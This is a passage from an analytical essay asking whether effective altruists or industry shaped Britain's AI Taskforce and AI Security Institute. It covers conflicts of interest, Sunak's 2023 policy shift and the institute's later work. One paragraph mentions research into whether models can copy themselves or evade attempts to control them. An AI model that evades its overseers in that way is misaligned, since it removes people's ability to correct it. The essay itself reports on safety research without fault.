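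Clifford had also owned shares in Faculty. His 2025 conditions required him to try to sell them, and he has since done so. So the Taskforce's chair and the vice-chair of its advisory board have both owned part of one of its eleven partners, though the declarations don't show whether either man held shares when Faculty won its contract. The two men had other business ties. By 2025 Clifford was an investor in Plural and in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. None of this is improper, and the British technology world is small, but it suggests that anyone worried about a closed group of insiders had at least as much reason to investigate the investors as the effective altruists.

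The same declaration contains one link to the movement's money. As the rules required, Clifford declared that a member of his family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had spent time on secondment at DSIT. The centre had received $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy. This is a weak link, because it runs through a relative's employer.

### Sunak and Clifford go to Anthropic

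In 2025 Rishi Sunak took a paid, part-time job as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers then had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). ACOBA's letter, *Business appointment application* (2025), records that as prime minister Sunak met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside other AI bosses on 24 May 2023, but never met the company one to one. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic, and the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

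The committee was more concerned about appearances. Sunak had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic", and the company might seem to be buying access to the British government. The committee therefore barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, or advising the company on government contracts, until July 2026, two years after he left office. The ban on using privileged information has no end date. Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

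The committee relied heavily on Sunak and the Cabinet Office for its facts, so its conclusion isn't definitive. But a job offer made after he had left Downing Street is weak evidence of his motives in 2023. The meeting on 24 May is better evidence, because the companies met him less than a month before he announced that the Taskforce would concentrate on safety.

In 2026 Clifford took a senior international role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, the state research agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that combining the two posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to him holding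 both posts, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between them.

Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying that he didn't want his new job to become a distraction. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, at the request of the business and science secretary, while the government looked for a successor. Onwurah called the decision "right" but said that important questions remained. In 2023 The Citizens had worried about Clifford's links to DeepMind, but his new job was at Anthropic, one of DeepMind's rivals.

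### Industry, movement or both?

The financial ties alone fit industry influence better than capture by effective altruists. Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic before he took office, and Sunak and Clifford later went to work for the company. None of the three is known to have taken money from an effective altruist funder. The movement's grants went mostly to organisations and laboratories that could advise the Taskforce but couldn't give it orders.

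This comparison is biased, though, because conflict rules make people declare their shares and directorships, which makes commercial interests easier to find. Clifford's conditions also told him to step back where a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias", but officials seldom treat a belief about AI as an interest, and they would be wrong to exclude everyone who holds such a belief. Dependence on a single donor falls between a commercial interest and a belief. A researcher whose laboratory depends on one foundation's grants has a stake in keeping that foundation's good opinion, even if the money goes to the university.

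The two influences are also hard to separate, because Christiano and Dario Amodei each had ties to both. By late 2026 Christiano had also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A critic could reasonably describe the companies and donors as a single network, whichever half was in charge, but their interests are partly different. A donor who fears catastrophe should want government tests to be as tough as possible, while a company may welcome government talk of catastrophe but object to a test that delays its product.

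### The Alignment Project

Since 2025 AISI has run a fund that openly combines public and private money, the Alignment Project. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment, usually with grants of up to £1 million. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and had over £27 million available, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

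The AI Security Institute lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic and venture funds, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not a named backer, but the project's seven expert advisers include Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's long-standing grantees.

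The companies are better represented among the advisers. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The government introduced Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano has joined. AISI exists partly to examine these companies' models, and it now relies on some of them to help pay for a research programme that it leads. There are good reasons for the arrangement, since AI companies ought to contribute to the cost of making their products safe, and the grants go to outside researchers rather than into the institute's own budget. But OpenAI could decline to renew its pledge, which gives it a little leverage of a kind that effective altruist donors never had over the Taskforce. The government's announcement gives a figure for OpenAI's contribution but not for the other backers', so readers can't tell how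 much of the £27 million is public money.

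## Did these links decide what the government did?

In March 2023 the government published a white paper that stressed the opportunities of AI. In mid-June, Sunak told a London technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". If effective altruists changed British policy, they probably did it in those three months, well before Christiano or Krueger had a post with the Taskforce.

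### Sunak's change of mind

Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that the tone of the AI white paper had perhaps stressed innovation "at the expense of safety", though its content had not. Punching Up's *The AI White Paper Explained* (2023) says the white paper covered risks to privacy, human rights and physical safety, but in late May it was already describing the paper as out of date.

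The white paper came out only four months after ChatGPT was released to the public. That same March, Elon Musk and about 1,000 other technology leaders signed the pause letter. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after that letter. Until then, he told ITPro Today in *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". The timing fits his account only loosely, because the government's case for the Taskforce was still mostly economic when it launched a month after the letter.

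The meeting on 24 May looks more important. Sunak received Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks of AI and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit, and all three agreed to let the government test their models before release.

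On this account, Sunak was already worried when the meeting began. He remembered it a little differently in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). There he said the three men told him that AI was speeding up, faster than even they had expected, and would have serious consequences for work and national security. Both accounts can be true, but in the second the companies are a source of his concern.

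TIME's order of events is also questionable, because the declaration did not appear until 30 May, six days after the meeting. The chief executives may have signed it earlier, and somebody may have shown Sunak the text in advance. Knowing who did so would provide the sort of evidence the critics have never had. Alternatively, TIME's two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have confused two conversations. In that case the declaration cannot have prompted Sunak's questions, though it could still have hardened his views before he met President Biden in Washington in early June and promoted his summit. On 7 June, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action.

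### Who was behind the extinction statement?

The one-sentence declaration urged governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. The Center for AI Safety, which later became a Taskforce partner, organised the declaration and had by then received about $10.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

This is the most plausible route by which effective altruist money may have influenced the prime minister's thinking. The movement's main funder paid for an organisation that produced a statement, and within a fortnight of the statement Sunak was telling his London audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". Neither version of The Citizens' investigation mentions the statement. Both concentrate on the Taskforce's members, most of whom arrived after the policy had changed.

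The statement's hundreds of signatures were never a good measure of what most AI researchers thought, because the organiser chose the wording, the timing and whom to approach, and a petition counts only the people who agree. Open Philanthropy's grants to the organiser make them a weaker measure still. But some eminent researchers and the heads of the three leading laboratories did sign an alarming claim. The grants don't make their worries any less sincere, although the executives had commercial interests of their own.

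The government had good reason to investigate, but no proof that the danger was real or that scientists agreed about it, so setting up a team to test the models was sensible. Persuading a prime minister through a public statement is ordinary campaigning, which falls well short of capture. Sunak could have ignored the statement without much consequence.

Sunak also had his own reasons to lead on AI. He was a deeply unpopular prime minister with an election due by January 2025, and Britain was looking for a role after Brexit. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy". Critics quoted by ITPro Today thought he was courting technology companies. These motives explain why Sunak wanted to lead on AI better than they explain why he focused on catastrophe. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States,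 said Sunak chose that focus because other forums, such as the G7, were already working on the other risks and he didn't want to duplicate their work.

Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation policy, credited "the AI Council and others" with driving the Taskforce. The council was a group of outside experts that the government had just disbanded. Greenhalgh had a reason to be generous to it, because peers on the Communications and Digital Committee were asking why ministers had let people think the council had failed to warn them. Still, if she was right, older and more conventional advisers than Christiano helped to start the Taskforce.

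### The official defence

DSIT did not respond to Byline Times, so the government's defence has to come from what it published and what its representatives told Parliament. In both, the government mostly explained why the institute should exist and said little about effective altruism.

Their main argument was that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". Hogarth said this to the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023, and Sunak was still saying it in 2026. Clifford gave the fullest version in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a week after the summit. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious rival, but commercial pressure would make such a delay much harder to repeat. He added that companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst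 cyber and biological threats. He expected the next models to cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4, and said neither the government nor the developers could predict what they would be able to do.

It is a good argument, and people can accept it without believing in longtermism or even thinking extinction is likely. That makes it harder to claim that only effective altruists' influence can explain the institute. Having GCHQ's director on the board also fits this argument.

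Officials also pointed to support from abroad. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley on the risks of frontier AI, which covered social harms as well as catastrophe. Effective altruists in London are very unlikely to have arranged that. But Clifford admitted that the text had to be "relatively high-level", and it created no obligations, so governments could sign it without sharing Sunak's priorities.

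The summit also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Each country could nominate experts, and by February 2024 Hogarth had reported that 30 countries, the EU and the UN had joined the discussions. This is better evidence of broad backing than the declaration, because Britain did not choose the whole panel. But it is not entirely independent evidence, because Bengio was one of the Taskforce's advisers and AISI provided the secretariat.

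When asked about his own interests, Hogarth said he had lost money by taking the job. It was unpaid, and he told the Lords committee that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to do it. This answers the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself. But his beliefs may be why he accepted the loss, so it doesn't answer the complaint about them.

### Present harms and missing voices

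The critics' best argument is that the government neglected the effects AI was already having on people's jobs, benefits and privacy. People who worked on those problems felt shut out. Campaigners complained about this in an open letter to Sunak before the summit, and the AI Now Institute similarly complained that worries about existential risk were eclipsing existing harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, urged attention to near-term risks in a London speech that Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) included in its round-up of the summit. An unnamed source quoted by ITPro Today said her office helped ensure that civil society leaders got invitations.

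Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the supposed split between present-day and existential risks was "massively oversold". Civil society groups attended the summit, and one session opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Clifford also rejected the split, but conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk".

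Judging by the budget, the critics were largely right about the government's priorities. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Committee that AISI would get about £400 million in total by the end of the decade. Another DSIT team, the central AI risk function, covered every kind of AI risk, including those unrelated to frontier models. When Baroness Harding asked for that team's budget, Greenhalgh did not know it. The government had also disbanded the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that year, and Camrose could not say how many ethicists the new institute had. He said the board was closed because its members' terms had ended and quarterly meetings were too slow, which may well be true.

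Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had other ideas for the Taskforce. He had chaired a group that suggested projects for it on DSIT's behalf, and he talked about working closely with staff in places such as government call centres. He wondered why the security work didn't belong in the Ministry of Defence. Hogarth called it "a sequencing challenge" and said the Taskforce would deal with national security first and build up the rest in parallel. He explained that people "inside the frontier community" had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biology. That community included effective altruists and people they had funded, so they probably helped set the order of work, along with colleagues who had no such ties and security officials who had worried about cyber and biological attacks for years.

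In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The peers agreed with campaigners about the imbalance but, unlike most of the campaigners, also worried about missed commercial opportunities. They warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, which they linked to the race between companies to dominate the market.

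### What the institute went on to do

If effective altruists had captured the government, it should have kept choosing what they wanted even when it had other reasons not to. Legislation is the clearest test. People who controlled a government and believed that AI could kill everybody would presumably want legal powers to inspect dangerous models and stop their release. Hogarth himself had proposed confining the most dangerous work to a single secure site. Sunak did neither. "The U.K.'s answer is not to rush to regulate," he said days before the summit, and his agreements with the companies were voluntary. Tudorache thought it made no sense to identify a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

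The companies had more bargaining power than the government from the start. TIME reports that in the summer of 2023 the government asked them for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. Clifford told MPs that November that "we have not asked at this stage for full model weights". He may have been speaking only of the current talks, but his answer didn't mention that the companies had refused an earlier request. The companies eventually agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

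Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that in November 2026 AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. Some effective altruists may have preferred to build expertise before asking for laws, so this doesn't rule out their influence. But three years without that power is hard to reconcile with capture by people who fear catastrophe. It fits the companies' interests much better, and also ordinary caution in a country that wants their investment.

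The research programme is stronger evidence for the critics. Three of the seven research areas that the AI Security Institute lists as examples are alignment, control (overseeing AI systems that may not be fully aligned) and autonomy, which includes whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Safety-minded effective altruists had been funding work on these subjects for years, and a ministry starting from scratch might well not have thought of them. Their inclusion is probably the clearest sign of the AI safety field's influence on the institute.

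The other four areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience. Security officials would have wanted the first two anyway, and the last two are closer to what the critics were asking for. The institute's first paper in *Science* was a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). That work concerns how chatbots affect people's opinions now, but discrimination, the critics' central example, is not on the list of areas.

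The institute also survived Sunak's departure, when a project that belonged to his circle should have struggled. Labour kept it and praised Britain's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety" in the government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In November 2026, under the third prime minister since its creation, the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its survival doesn't prove that it wasn't captured, since a captured body can also outlast an election, and some of the same people stayed on. But Starmer and Burnham had no obvious reason to protect Sunak's project unless they found it useful.

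The institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" in 2025 is harder to interpret. Ministers were clearly able to redirect it. Its new work on crime was hardly a longtermist priority, and Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, became its director later that year. Yet ministers dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work and kept alignment, so the people who had originally complained about effective altruists lost the most. Peter Kyle chose to keep the alignment work, which a minister hostile to the movement could have cut.

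By 2026, some dangers that had sounded speculative at Bletchley were practical problems. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. It published its findings within six days. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the decision to create AISI looked shrewder "with each passing day".

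None of this shows why Sunak acted in 2023, because a prime minister can make a good decision on bad advice, but it does make an ideological explanation less necessary. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. That help makes them imperfect comparisons, and the same donors and researchers were active in both Washington and London. Even so, effective altruists are unlikely to have captured all of these governments.

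### The charge returns in America

The accusation has since been repeated in the United States. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in Fortune. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The poll can't show that a foundation made Americans warier, because they could have plenty of other reasons, including worries about their jobs. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and realising the benefits. In the same article, a defender of the movement dismissed the idea that it was a quasi-religion, saying that it saved 50,000 lives a year.

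Trump administration officials were still attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, as Nolan and Forlini reported. That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, but the reported reasons for the request had nothing to do with effective altruism. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives one reason, that these are "American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the other, that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Sacks's complaint was about American public opinion.

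The White House reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. An earlier sign came in May, when The Star reported that the administration was considering British-style rules for vetting AI models.
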